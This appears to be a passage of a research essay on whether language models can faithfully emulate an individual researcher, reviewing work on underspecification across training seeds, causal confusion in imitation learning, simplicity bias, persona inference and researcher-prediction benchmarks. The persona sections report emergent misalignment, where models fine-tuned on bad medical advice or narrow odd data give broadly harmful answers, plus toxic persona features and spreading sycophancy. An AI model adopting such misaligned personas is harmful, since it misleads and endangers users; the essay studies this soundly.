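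A corpus mixes the researcher's judgement with her circumstances in a similar way. If reviewers in her field insist on experiments, one training run might produce a model that relies on signs of what reviewers want, and another might produce one that relies on signs of what she finds convincing. Both models would predict her papers. In a preliminary check, D'Amour and colleagues also found that a kidney network trained without times of day did just as well in ordinary testing. So a builder who knows which hints a model ought to ignore may be able to remove them without making the model fit the data less well. To do this for the researcher, the builder would need to know which features of her papers reflect her circumstances.

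Models trained on the same data can also differ in how reliable their confidence is. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly in reliability for a fifth type. A model of a person that expresses the right amount of doubt about familiar problems may therefore be badly overconfident about new ones, and we couldn't tell this from its record on the familiar ones.

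### A hundred runs of BERT

In a larger experiment on a single task, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer changed.

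In ordinary testing, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models used grammar or a shortcut, which is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on types of sentence where the shortcut fails. Random guessing would score 50.

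| Why the shortcut fails | Worst run | Best run | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The first sentence contains a phrase like "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The first sentence contains a clause like "who the tourists saw" | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The first sentence joins two nouns with "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The first sentence is passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

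Like the forty papers, BERT's training examples presumably fit more than one rule. Ordinary testing used more examples of the same kind, so it couldn't show which rule a run had learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues, which is evidence that the runs learned different things and that the spread in their results isn't just noise. The runs that do well on the difficult sentences and those that fail lie in separate *basins*, which are regions of weight settings separated by settings with worse training error. The successful runs use grammar, while the others treat a sentence more or less as a bag of words.

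McCoy and colleagues think many basins are equally attractive to BERT, so chance differences in the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one it ends up in. Because they changed both at once, their experiment doesn't show which matters more. They also guessed the runs would vary even more if the pretraining differed between runs.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, varying the random seed at both stages. Both seeds affected the results. One stress test measured how closely a model's associations between jobs and gender followed American employment statistics. On a sentence-similarity task, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them did the task about equally well. On a task about what pronouns refer to, models from the same pretraining tended to resemble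 each other, so how far a model relied on a stereotype depended partly on the pretraining seed.

### Imitators that follow the wrong cause

Imitation learning, which trains a system to do what an expert did in recorded demonstrations, is closer to copying a person than labelling sentences is. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) examine what happens when an imitator learns to predict the expert's actions from something that didn't cause them.

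They illustrate this with a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light reliably indicates whether the driver is braking. An imitator could therefore match nearly all of the driver's recorded actions by braking whenever the light is on. This rule would be useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the imitator has braked.

De Haan and colleagues trained two imitators on the same demonstrations of a task. One could also see the expert's previous action, which in the video game Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't seen, and in Pong the imitator with the number predicted them slightly better. But when the imitators played for themselves, the one with the number did worse.

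This comparison is between imitators with different inputs, so it doesn't show that a change of seed would have the same effect. The later paper *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that de Haan and colleagues deliberately added the misleading signal to simplified environments. But de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which nobody deliberately added a misleading signal. An imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted the driver better than one that couldn't, but in use it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

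Causal confusion could easily affect an emulation that writes a long piece of research one step at a time, because it predicts each step partly from the steps before it. In the researcher's papers, a paragraph about an experiment usually follows another one. Two rules predict this:

- She carries on with whatever method she used in the last paragraph.
- She carries on experimenting as long as experiments are informative.

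Both rules work on her papers because she chose the earlier paragraphs sensibly. When the emulation works alone, it writes those paragraphs itself. Under the first rule, it would keep using whatever method it started with, so a chance opening sentence could decide its approach to the whole problem. Under the second, it would stop running experiments once they were no longer useful. Having the emulation write the next paragraph of one of her real papers can't distinguish these rules, because the earlier paragraphs are always hers. A better test would be to have it write several pages from a poor beginning and check whether it recovers.

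Recorded demonstrations generally don't show which correlates of an action cause it, so de Haan and colleagues used interventions. They trained one network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then looked for the right subset, either by letting the network act and watching its score or by asking the expert what to do where the subsets led to different actions. In two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. Questioning the expert helped in those tasks but not in the video games. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state and use the results to work out which inputs the imitator should ignore, without questioning an expert.

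Someone building an emulation of an absent researcher has no score to monitor and no expert to consult. The builder can still change the emulation's inputs, for example by replacing an experimental opening with a theoretical one, and see whether its answer changes. This shows what the emulation relies on, but not whether the researcher relied on the same things.

### A measured preference for simple functions

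Chance effects of the random seed can't fully explain how networks generalise. Trained networks do much better on new inputs than a function picked at random from those that fit the training data, so they must have a strong inductive bias.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this bias in a small network. The network takes seven yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no output, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function came up. An unbiased process would hardly ever produce the same function twice, but some functions came up very often. These were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten the list of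 their 128 outputs. Extrapolating from these counts, the researchers estimated that the most probable function was about 10^39 times as probable as the least probable.

So an untrained network has something like a prior, which roughly follows Solomonoff's rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, explain why this matters. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If all functions were equally probable, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, complex ones would take up nearly all the probability. In an ordinary network, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which offsets the growth in the number of functions and gives simple ones a real chance.

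Training then works roughly as Bayes' rule did with the forty papers, where only the prior could separate hypotheses that fit equally well. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across many data sets in which ordinary training produced each function about as often as this reasoning predicts.

They also showed that a builder can change the prior by accident. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10^19 functions that fit, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. The runs reached many different functions. When the starting weights had a narrow spread, the most common result was typically simpler than the function that had generated the data. When the spread was wide, the results were typically more complex, and they made many more mistakes on simple targets. Nobody would regard this technical setting as a claim about the data, but in a person-model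 a setting like it could help to decide whether the researcher has exceptions to her rules.

The type of network can have a similar effect. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McCoy and others, who trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial data that fit two generalisations. Some types learned the same generalisation in every run, while for others it varied with the seed.

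### Where simplicity misleads

The bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple. In both sets of experiments, networks did poorly on complex ones. If the researcher makes an exception for failures that can't be repeated, a network with this bias will tend not to learn that exception unless it needs it to fit the corpus.

Goodman's point that simplicity depends on vocabulary also applies to a network's inputs. Suppose a small network receives two facts about each of the researcher's problems, whether experiments are cheap and whether a failure is repeatable. The rules "she experiments if it's cheap" and "she experiments if failure is repeatable" are then equally simple, since each copies one input. Now replace the second input with whether the two answers match. The network still has the same information, but the repeatability rule is harder because it has to combine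 both inputs. The implausible rule "she experiments if the answers match" is now as simple as the rule about cheap experiments. In a language model, the features come from pretraining, and nobody chose them to describe her.

The preference for simplicity can also be too weak. Abudy and colleagues took three networks that already followed the exact rule for an artificial language and trained them further by *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Even with standard penalties on large weights, meant to discourage overfitting, training moved the networks away from the exact rule and made their test scores worse. Abudy and colleagues couldn't check whether a penalty on description length would have prevented this, because gradient descent can't use one. A slightly wrong rule can fit a finite sample better than the right one because it also fits accidents in the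 sample. A person-model that started with the right rule about the researcher could therefore lose it if further training on her papers rewarded it for predicting accidents in them.

### Whether larger models vary less

Results from before 2025 are mixed on whether this problem goes away in larger networks. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a larger image classifier that others had pretrained on about 300 million images. The table shows how often two copies of each model gave different labels, for ordinary photographs and for photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

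| | Ordinary photographs | Unusual positions and settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 16% | 51% |
| Larger pretrained classifier | 6% | 25% |

The larger model is more accurate, which leaves less room for its copies to disagree, but disagreements fell by more than errors did. However, all its copies started from the same pretrained weights, while the copies of ResNet-50 were trained from scratch. The larger model's scores varied less on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast.

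A larger version of BERT varied more in error rate between fine-tuning runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning each version 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. Part of that spread comes from luck with the particular test sentences. Without it, the estimates are 0.21 and 2.08. However, this was ordinary testing on a task where fine-tuning the larger BERT is unstable, so the results may be weak evidence about stress tests.

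These results are a reason to measure the variation in a current model, but they don't show how large it is. Anyone fine-tuning a person-model can measure it by repeating the training with ten seeds and comparing the answers on new problems.

### When every run agrees

If the ten models disagree about the new problem, the corpus and the training procedure don't determine the answer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models can all make the same mistake. None of McCoy's 100 runs got more than 4 per cent of the passive sentences right, and they agreed almost perfectly because they had all learned the same shortcut. In ordinary testing, all 100 runs gave the same answer on 72 per cent of the examples, and that answer was wrong on 526 of them. A few of these may be errors in the official answers, but many are ordinary mistakes by the models.

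D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which a misleading feature improves the score on ordinary test data, so every good run learns it. They mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Retraining with a new seed won't remove this fault, because the marks do help predict the diagnosis in those data.

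McCoy and colleagues suggest that a stronger inductive bias would make runs more consistent, and point out that children who hear very different sentences end up with much the same grammar. A stronger bias probably would have this effect, but it would do so even if it favoured the wrong rule. Agreement with other speakers is close to being the standard of correctness for grammar, whereas ten copies of a person-model can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the person would do.

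The proportion of runs that give an answer is also easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose 70 of 100 person-models predict that the researcher would run the experiment. If Mingard and colleagues are right about training, that 70 per cent mostly reflects the training procedure's prior. It is the probability that she would run the experiment only if that prior suits her, and the runs can't show whether it does.

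Changing the seed varies only a small part of what could differ between models. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem, since builders also make many arbitrary choices about network design, data format and training schedule. For a person-model, the most important factor left unvaried may be the pretrained language model. A hundred fine-tunings of one language model all start from what it learned from other people's text. If it learned from that text to describe anyone with forty experimental papers as someone who "trusts experiment over argument", all hundred may predict that the person would run an experiment. A person-model that works from a prompt has no training to repeat, and resampling its answers leaves its weights unchanged.

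## Experiments on which persona a language model infers from narrow data

A language model has already learned from other people's text, so fine-tuning it on the researcher's papers, or putting them in its prompt, gives it evidence about whose writing to continue. In several recent experiments, a little evidence on one topic changed a model's answers to questions on almost everything else.

### Many characters that fit the same text

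A *persona* is the kind of character or author a language model writes as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what they write. Models may learn to infer a speaker's persona because it makes the rest of the speaker's text easier to predict.

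Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model's predictions at any point in a text are spread across the many characters consistent with the text so far, rather than based on one character chosen in advance. They compare this to twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but a language model only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

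An emulation of the researcher could do the same with the trial that can fail only once. Her forty experimental papers are like forty questions that all the remaining candidates answer the same way. The emulation might run the trial in one attempt and argue against it in the next, and each answer could follow sensibly from its own first paragraph. Two copies working on one project might then follow different rules, both consistent with everything she published.

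Shanahan and colleagues mention that the problem in the game is easy to fix by having the model write its object in hidden notes at the start. A builder could likewise have the emulation write down the researcher's rule before it begins. Copies that all shared those notes would be consistent with each other, but the rule would still be a guess.

Their paper is mostly about models trained only to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it makes a testable prediction. If people who give a certain odd answer also tend to differ in other ways, training a model on that answer should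 change the model in those ways too.

### Old names for birds

In late 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the answer is a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of American states as 38 and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

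Those two answers belong to different decades, since the telegraph was new in the 1840s and the United States had 38 states only between 1876 and 1889. This mismatch fits the caution of Betley and colleagues, who don't claim that the model adopted one coherent character. The persona may be a loose set of behaviours and characters with only the 19th century in common.

In another experiment, they trained a model to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. A tool that separates the network's internal activity into recognisable features showed that features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not. Similarly, a model trained on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and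 the 1940s.

Betley and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that the results aren't specific to GPT-4.1. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the bird-name effect was much weaker in those models.

A further experiment tested whether a model could extend a pattern to American presidents missing from its training data. The model succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training error showed no matching change, so it could not be used on its own to tell successful runs from failed ones.

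### Why the model didn't confine the change to birds

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with a version of Bayes' rule. Consider three hypotheses about the character giving the answers:

- M: a modern assistant.
- C: a 19th-century speaker.
- B: a 19th-century speaker when the question is about birds, and a modern assistant otherwise.

C fits far better than M, because a modern assistant would hardly ever answer only with obsolete names. If each name were ten times as probable under C as under M, the 208 names would favour C by a factor of 10^208, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior for M. But B makes the names exactly as probable as C does, so only the prior can favour one of these two over the other, as with the rules that fit the researcher's forty papers. B has the same form as "rigorous in her own field".

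It isn't hard to recognise when to apply B, since all the training questions ask for a bird. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference between B and C comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1 had presumably been trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers, real and fictional, and none by anyone who became a 19th-century speaker only when naming birds. It should therefore have had a better representation of C before the fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning also made only three passes through the examples, so the model probably stayed close to the representations it already had. They present all of this as speculation.

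If they are right, pretraining favours common kinds of speaker, much as Goodman's entrenchment favours common words, and these may not be the kind that produced the data. These 208 answers came from 21st-century researchers who used old bird names but know that there are fifty states. "A modern person using old names for some purpose" is true and fits the answers as well as C does, but the model's answers on other subjects followed C.

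### What an exception costs a network

The explanation assumes that the rule with the exception is harder for a network to represent. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, had already tested a similar assumption on different data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, which fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical". The model gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, to about 40 per cent of general questions. Researchers call this spread of misalignment beyond a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

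Turner and colleagues then tried to teach the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The bad behaviour still spread when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when they diluted it enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine. This produced models that gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

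So the network could represent the narrow rule, and the researchers could compare it with the broad one. They measured the *parameter norm*, the overall size of the changes to the weights. The narrow rule typically needed a larger norm to reach its best fit to the training data. Random disturbances to the weights also damaged it faster. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the models went back to the broad rule.

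This supports the idea that training favours the broad rule, but the narrow rule fitted the training data worse, even at its best norm. One possible explanation, from the discussion below the post, is that a model following the narrow rule has to classify each question as medical or not, and some are borderline, such as one about jaw pain that might be a dental problem. If the model gives a question only a 95 per cent chance of being medical, it has to leave some probability for good advice, so it fits worse when the training answer is bad. If 300 of the 6,000 questions were like this, the broad rule would make the data (1/0.95)^300, or about five million, times as probable as the narrow rule would.

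Nobody had confirmed this explanation at the time. If it is correct, an exception can lower a rule's fit as well as its prior. Two rules that would fit a corpus equally well if applied perfectly may not fit equally well when a network implements them, because the network's slight uncertainty about when an exception applies could count against a true exception. This might lower the fit of a clause that limits the researcher's experiments to repeatable failures, because her papers probably include failures that were repeatable only with difficulty.

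Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The narrow models were trained under an extra penalty, and there is no reason to expect that to improve their fit to the medical data. The return to the broad rule after the penalty was removed is more convincing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for narrower solutions by trying different schedules for the size of the training steps in runs on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well and behaved clearly better on other subjects.

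The 40 per cent figure may be too high. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data also appeared misaligned under the usual scoring method. People who read the answers found that the method had counted as misaligned several types of response that don't show a broad change. This problem matters less for the comparison of norms.

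There is also some evidence that the broad trait exists as a unit inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal "toxic persona" feature that becomes active after training on incorrect answers in many domains. Researchers could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or suppressing such features. Adjusting one existing feature seems easier to learn than building a new condition about medicine.

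### Personas from a prompt alone

A prompt can shift a model's persona without any change to its weights. In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions paired with answers that were true of Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless on its own, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. With about six facts in the prompt, it answered as Hitler half the time, and with about fifteen it did so almost always.

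The proportion follows an S-shaped, or *sigmoid*, curve, which is what Bayes' rule would produce if each fact multiplied the odds of the persona by a constant. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4,096 and each fact multiplies them by 4:

| Facts in the prompt | Odds of the persona | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 4,096 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

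The odds grow at a steady rate, but nearly all of the visible change happens between the third and ninth facts. A builder who adds a researcher's papers to a prompt one at a time might therefore see little effect at first and then a sudden change of character.

The model's opinions changed along with its stated identity. On five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its average score for good behaviour fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, many of which the persona hardly affected, the score fell from about 91 to about 74. None of the facts in the prompt concerned politics or ethics, so the model must have drawn these opinions from what it learned in pretraining about the person the facts fit. Someone building a model of a famous person would want roughly this behaviour.

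The same prompts affected other models differently. GPT-4.1 took on the identity at most about 90 per cent of the time, and its behaviour score fell only to between 70 and 80. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the models tested.

Perhaps the most informative result is that Berczi and colleagues saw essentially no shift in persona when they put up to 90 examples of the old bird names, the Israeli dishes or the German city names in a prompt. They suggest that a prompt works only if its facts point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining data, as facts about a famous man do but a list of birds doesn't. This is plausible, but their experiment differed from the original in other ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on more than twice as many bird names, going through them three times. Berczi and colleagues also worked mostly with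 open-weight models, in which even fine-tuning on bird names has a weaker effect.

Whatever the reason, the same writings can produce a strong persona when a builder fine-tunes on them and none when the builder puts them in a prompt. Berczi and colleagues think that both methods add to the same running total of evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of a persona = log-odds from earlier training + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt

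They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then tried to restore its usual persona by adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt. This recovered about 68 per cent of the lost behaviour score after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14 per cent after five. If other personas behave the same way, a model fine-tuned heavily on a researcher's old papers may be hard to correct later with a note in the prompt saying that she has changed her mind.

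### Which kinds of author might fill the gaps

None of these experiments modelled a researcher, so applying their results to one is an inference. If a model can infer a century from bird names and politics from dishes, it may also infer a familiar type of scientist from a researcher's forty experimental papers, and then use that type's opinions on questions her papers don't answer.

Suppose the researcher writes about catastrophic risks from AI but has never published her opinion that slowing AI development would make those risks worse. Many people who write about these risks want development to slow down. A person-model that fills the gap with the views of similar authors would probably answer that she supports a slowdown, much as the model trained on Israeli dishes gave answers that favored one side in politics.

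The problem should be smaller for her corpus than for a list of two hundred bird names, which contains almost no information about an individual. Her forty papers might contain 200,000 words of her reasoning, and details of how she argues could distinguish her from the standard type. A guess based on similar researchers is also often better than no guess, though it is least reliable where her opinions are unusual among people who otherwise write like her.

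The AI assistant's own persona could also fill gaps left by a person's writings. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's default persona still influences its answers when a prompt tells it to be someone else. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, and it still refused about 24 per cent of them. When they fine-tuned it to accept such requests and then instructed it to refuse them, it accepted 26 per cent. So if an emulation of the researcher declines to run the irreversible trial, the answer might come from her, as the hypothesis that she experiments only where failure can be repeated would imply, or from the caution that AI companies train into their assistants. One test would be to ask the same model to imitate a notoriously reckless scientist and see whether it still declines.

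Context might change which type the model infers. Models that learn to write insecure code can become broadly malicious, but Marks and colleagues report that this doesn't happen if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing the same code on request is no evidence of bad character. Similarly, fine-tuning on one of the researcher's papers together with a referee's demand for an experiment could have a different effect from fine-tuning on the paper alone, since the experiment would then be weaker evidence of what she finds convincing.

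### How far anyone can predict the spread

Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory for predicting which broad change a narrow set of data will cause, and that such a theory may be hard to find. They also distinguish explaining the bird result after seeing it from predicting the next such result.

Several groups have since made progress on the narrower question of how far a known trait will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far each test question lies from the training questions in the original model's internal representations. In all twelve settings, the misbehaviour was weaker on more distant questions, with an average correlation of about −0.72. So the similarity between questions in the model's representations before fine-tuning helps determine where a trait spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise used the model's activity before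 fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between questions. They add that the original model can't be the whole explanation, because different training data produced different patterns of misbehaviour.

The system prompt used in training, meaning the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, also affects how widely a learned behaviour appears. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. A behaviour learned under a prompt close to the model's default persona, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to appear under other prompts too. A behaviour learned under a prompt that evoked a more distant persona tended to be limited to that prompt. The correlation between the persona's distance from the default and the narrowness of the behaviour was 0.72 for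 one base model and 0.59 for the other.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that holds fairly well across five models. They trained each on unsafe answers in one domain and measured how often its answers were unsafe there and in other domains. The two rates follow

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

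where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope β describes how strongly the trait carries over. Changing the usual penalty on large weights, or limiting how complex the changes to the weights could be, hardly affected the slope. Changing which layers of the network they trained affected it much more. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

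For example, suppose that both kinds of model give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 31 per cent of the time when half of their medical advice is unsafe. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 55 per cent in models whose first layers were trained and about 45 per cent in those whose last layers were trained. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

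If a researcher's rigour spreads the way unsafe advice does, a builder could move a person-model towards "rigorous everywhere" by training its early layers, or towards "rigorous in her own field" by training its late ones. Either way, the model would perform the same on the topics she wrote about, so her papers give no reason to prefer either set of layers. The builder could use the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found to predict how far rigour will spread in the model, but not how far it spreads in the researcher herself.

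All of these methods also require someone to choose in advance which trait to measure. To predict the result with the Israeli dishes, a researcher would first have had to think of asking a model about politics after training it to name food.

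## Tests on models of real researchers and other individuals

The models trained on old bird names and Israeli dishes weren't meant to copy a real person, so nobody could mark their answers right or wrong. To mark a model of a person, a tester needs someone who has written enough to train it on and whose answers to new problems are on record. Researchers who change topic meet both requirements, because their earlier papers can serve as the corpus and their later papers as the answers.

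### Predicting a researcher's next topic

Gu and colleagues built a test of this kind from 3,422 papers by their 217 AI researchers. They sorted each person's papers into topics, usually two or three, and held back the topic with the latest average date. The papers in that topic were most often about two years newer than the rest. Their main experiments use the 100 researchers whose introductions PhD students had annotated by hand.

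For each paper on the held-back topic, a language model received a statement of the problem and had to write an approach and a solution. Gu and colleagues compared five versions of the prompt:

- No history: the problem and nothing else.
- Another author: material from two papers by randomly chosen other researchers.
- Earlier topics: material from two of the researcher's own papers on her earlier topics.
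- Same topic: material from two of her other papers on the held-back topic.
- Answer key: the real paper's motivation and core idea.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored each text from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real paper and for five kinds of consistency with the researcher's habits. One kind, "foundational premise", means framing problems the way she usually does, for example by tracing them to noise in the data. The table gives average scores for three of the models.

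| Prompt | GPT-5.1, premise | Gemini 2.5, premise | Llama 3.1, premise | GPT-5.1, similarity to the real paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No history | 4.16 | 3.81 | 3.03 | 3.64 |
| Another author | 4.08 | 3.54 | 2.74 | 3.49 |
| Earlier topics | 4.26 | 3.78 | 3.02 | 3.62 |
| Same topic | 4.51 | 4.10 | 3.55 | 3.72 |
| Answer key | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.77 | 3.99 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that whose papers a model is given makes a difference, because models do better with the researcher's own papers than with a stranger's. They also conclude that models mostly fail to carry her way of thinking from one topic to another, because models do much better with her papers on the same topic than with her earlier ones.

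Compared with using no history, giving the models two of the researcher's earlier papers raised GPT-5.1's premise score by 0.10 and left the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 almost unchanged. The earlier papers didn't help predict what the researcher would propose next. Of the 19 models that Gu and colleagues tested, 18 wrote proposals less similar to the real paper when given the earlier papers than when given none, and the other showed no difference.

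The prompt may be partly to blame. It instructed the model to act as "a brilliant researcher" and use the past work as inspiration, but didn't instruct it to answer as that work's author would. The main fault Gu and colleagues found was that models borrowed particular techniques from the old papers, which is a reasonable way to follow those instructions. The past work was also only two papers, from a corpus that usually had about ten on earlier topics. In one example, the problem is whether language models can teach weaker ones, and the past work includes a paper on how models handle words like "and" and "or". A reader who knew the author well might see the connection, but it is hard to see how anyone could find it in one summary of the older paper.

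The advantage over a stranger's papers may also have little to do with the individual. A randomly chosen AI researcher may work on speech or bioinformatics, while a researcher's own earlier papers are usually in a field close to that of her new paper. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the person with the effect of the field, which a test using papers by a different author in the same field would separate. The high scores in the same-topic condition need the same control, because two papers on that topic by a competitor might have produced scores as high as two of hers did.

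### What the scores measure

Under the scoring instructions, a 3 means text that any researcher in the field could have written. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.16 on premise with no information about the author except the problem, which presumably came from her own introduction. Either the problem statement reveals much about how she frames things, or GPT-5-nano scores any competent proposal highly. In both cases, a score of 4.26 is weak evidence that a model has captured anything specific to the author.

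GPT-5-nano also scores each text against a profile of the researcher's thinking, which Gu and colleagues built partly from the paper the model had to predict. A text that resembles that paper in topic is therefore likely to score well for consistency with the researcher. This probably explains some of the gap between 4.26 and 4.51.

Three senior PhD students rated some of the texts as well, 100 for each model and prompt. The table shows their ratings of GPT-5.1.

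| Rating | Earlier topics | Same topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the author's thinking | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of her past research | 51% | 26% |
| A failed attempt to think as she does | 38% | 67% |
| Successful transfer of her way of thinking | 2% | 4% |

The raters' agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too low to draw conclusions from the difference between 2 and 4 per cent, though successes were clearly rare. It would help to know how the same raters would grade the researcher's real text. If they recognised her way of thinking in only 20 of 100 real introductions, 2 in 100 would be much less damning.

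Published introductions are also an imperfect standard for scoring a model's proposals, because they leave out the ideas that failed. A perfect model of the researcher on the first day of a project might propose her actual first idea and score lower because that idea never reached the paper.

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models. Training a separate copy for each researcher changed the premise score by no more than 0.02. Training one model on everybody's papers, with a short profile to identify each researcher, increased word overlap with the real text but reduced most of the consistency scores. For Qwen-3, overlap rose from 23.1 to 27.2 per cent and the premise score fell from 3.51 to 2.71. Gu and colleagues suggest that joint training averages people's habits and erases what is specific to each.

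This may be right, but bias in GPT-5-nano's scoring could also explain part of the fall. GPT-5.1 had the highest premise score of all the models and the lowest word overlap, at 9.5 per cent. If GPT-5-nano gives higher scores to the elaborate proposals that large language models write, it will lower a model's score for learning to write like a published introduction. Either way, a builder who measured progress by how closely the output matched the person's words would have judged the joint training a success.

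### Learning taste from ratings

Researchers can say directly which ideas they like, which adds to the evidence from their papers. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built the 217-researcher benchmark, used such ratings to build idea generators for individual researchers. Language models wrote five ideas for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to an online research tool. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models also rated them.

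For each rater, they trained a *reward model*, which predicts how much that rater would like an idea. They used 320 of the requests for training and the other 80 for testing. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as a PhD researcher who had given them different ratings. Guessing would score 50%.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Correct on PhD 1's preferences | Correct on PhD 2's preferences |
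| --- | --- | --- |
| PhD 1 | 76.56% | 74.64% |
| PhD 2 | 74.67% | 79.96% |
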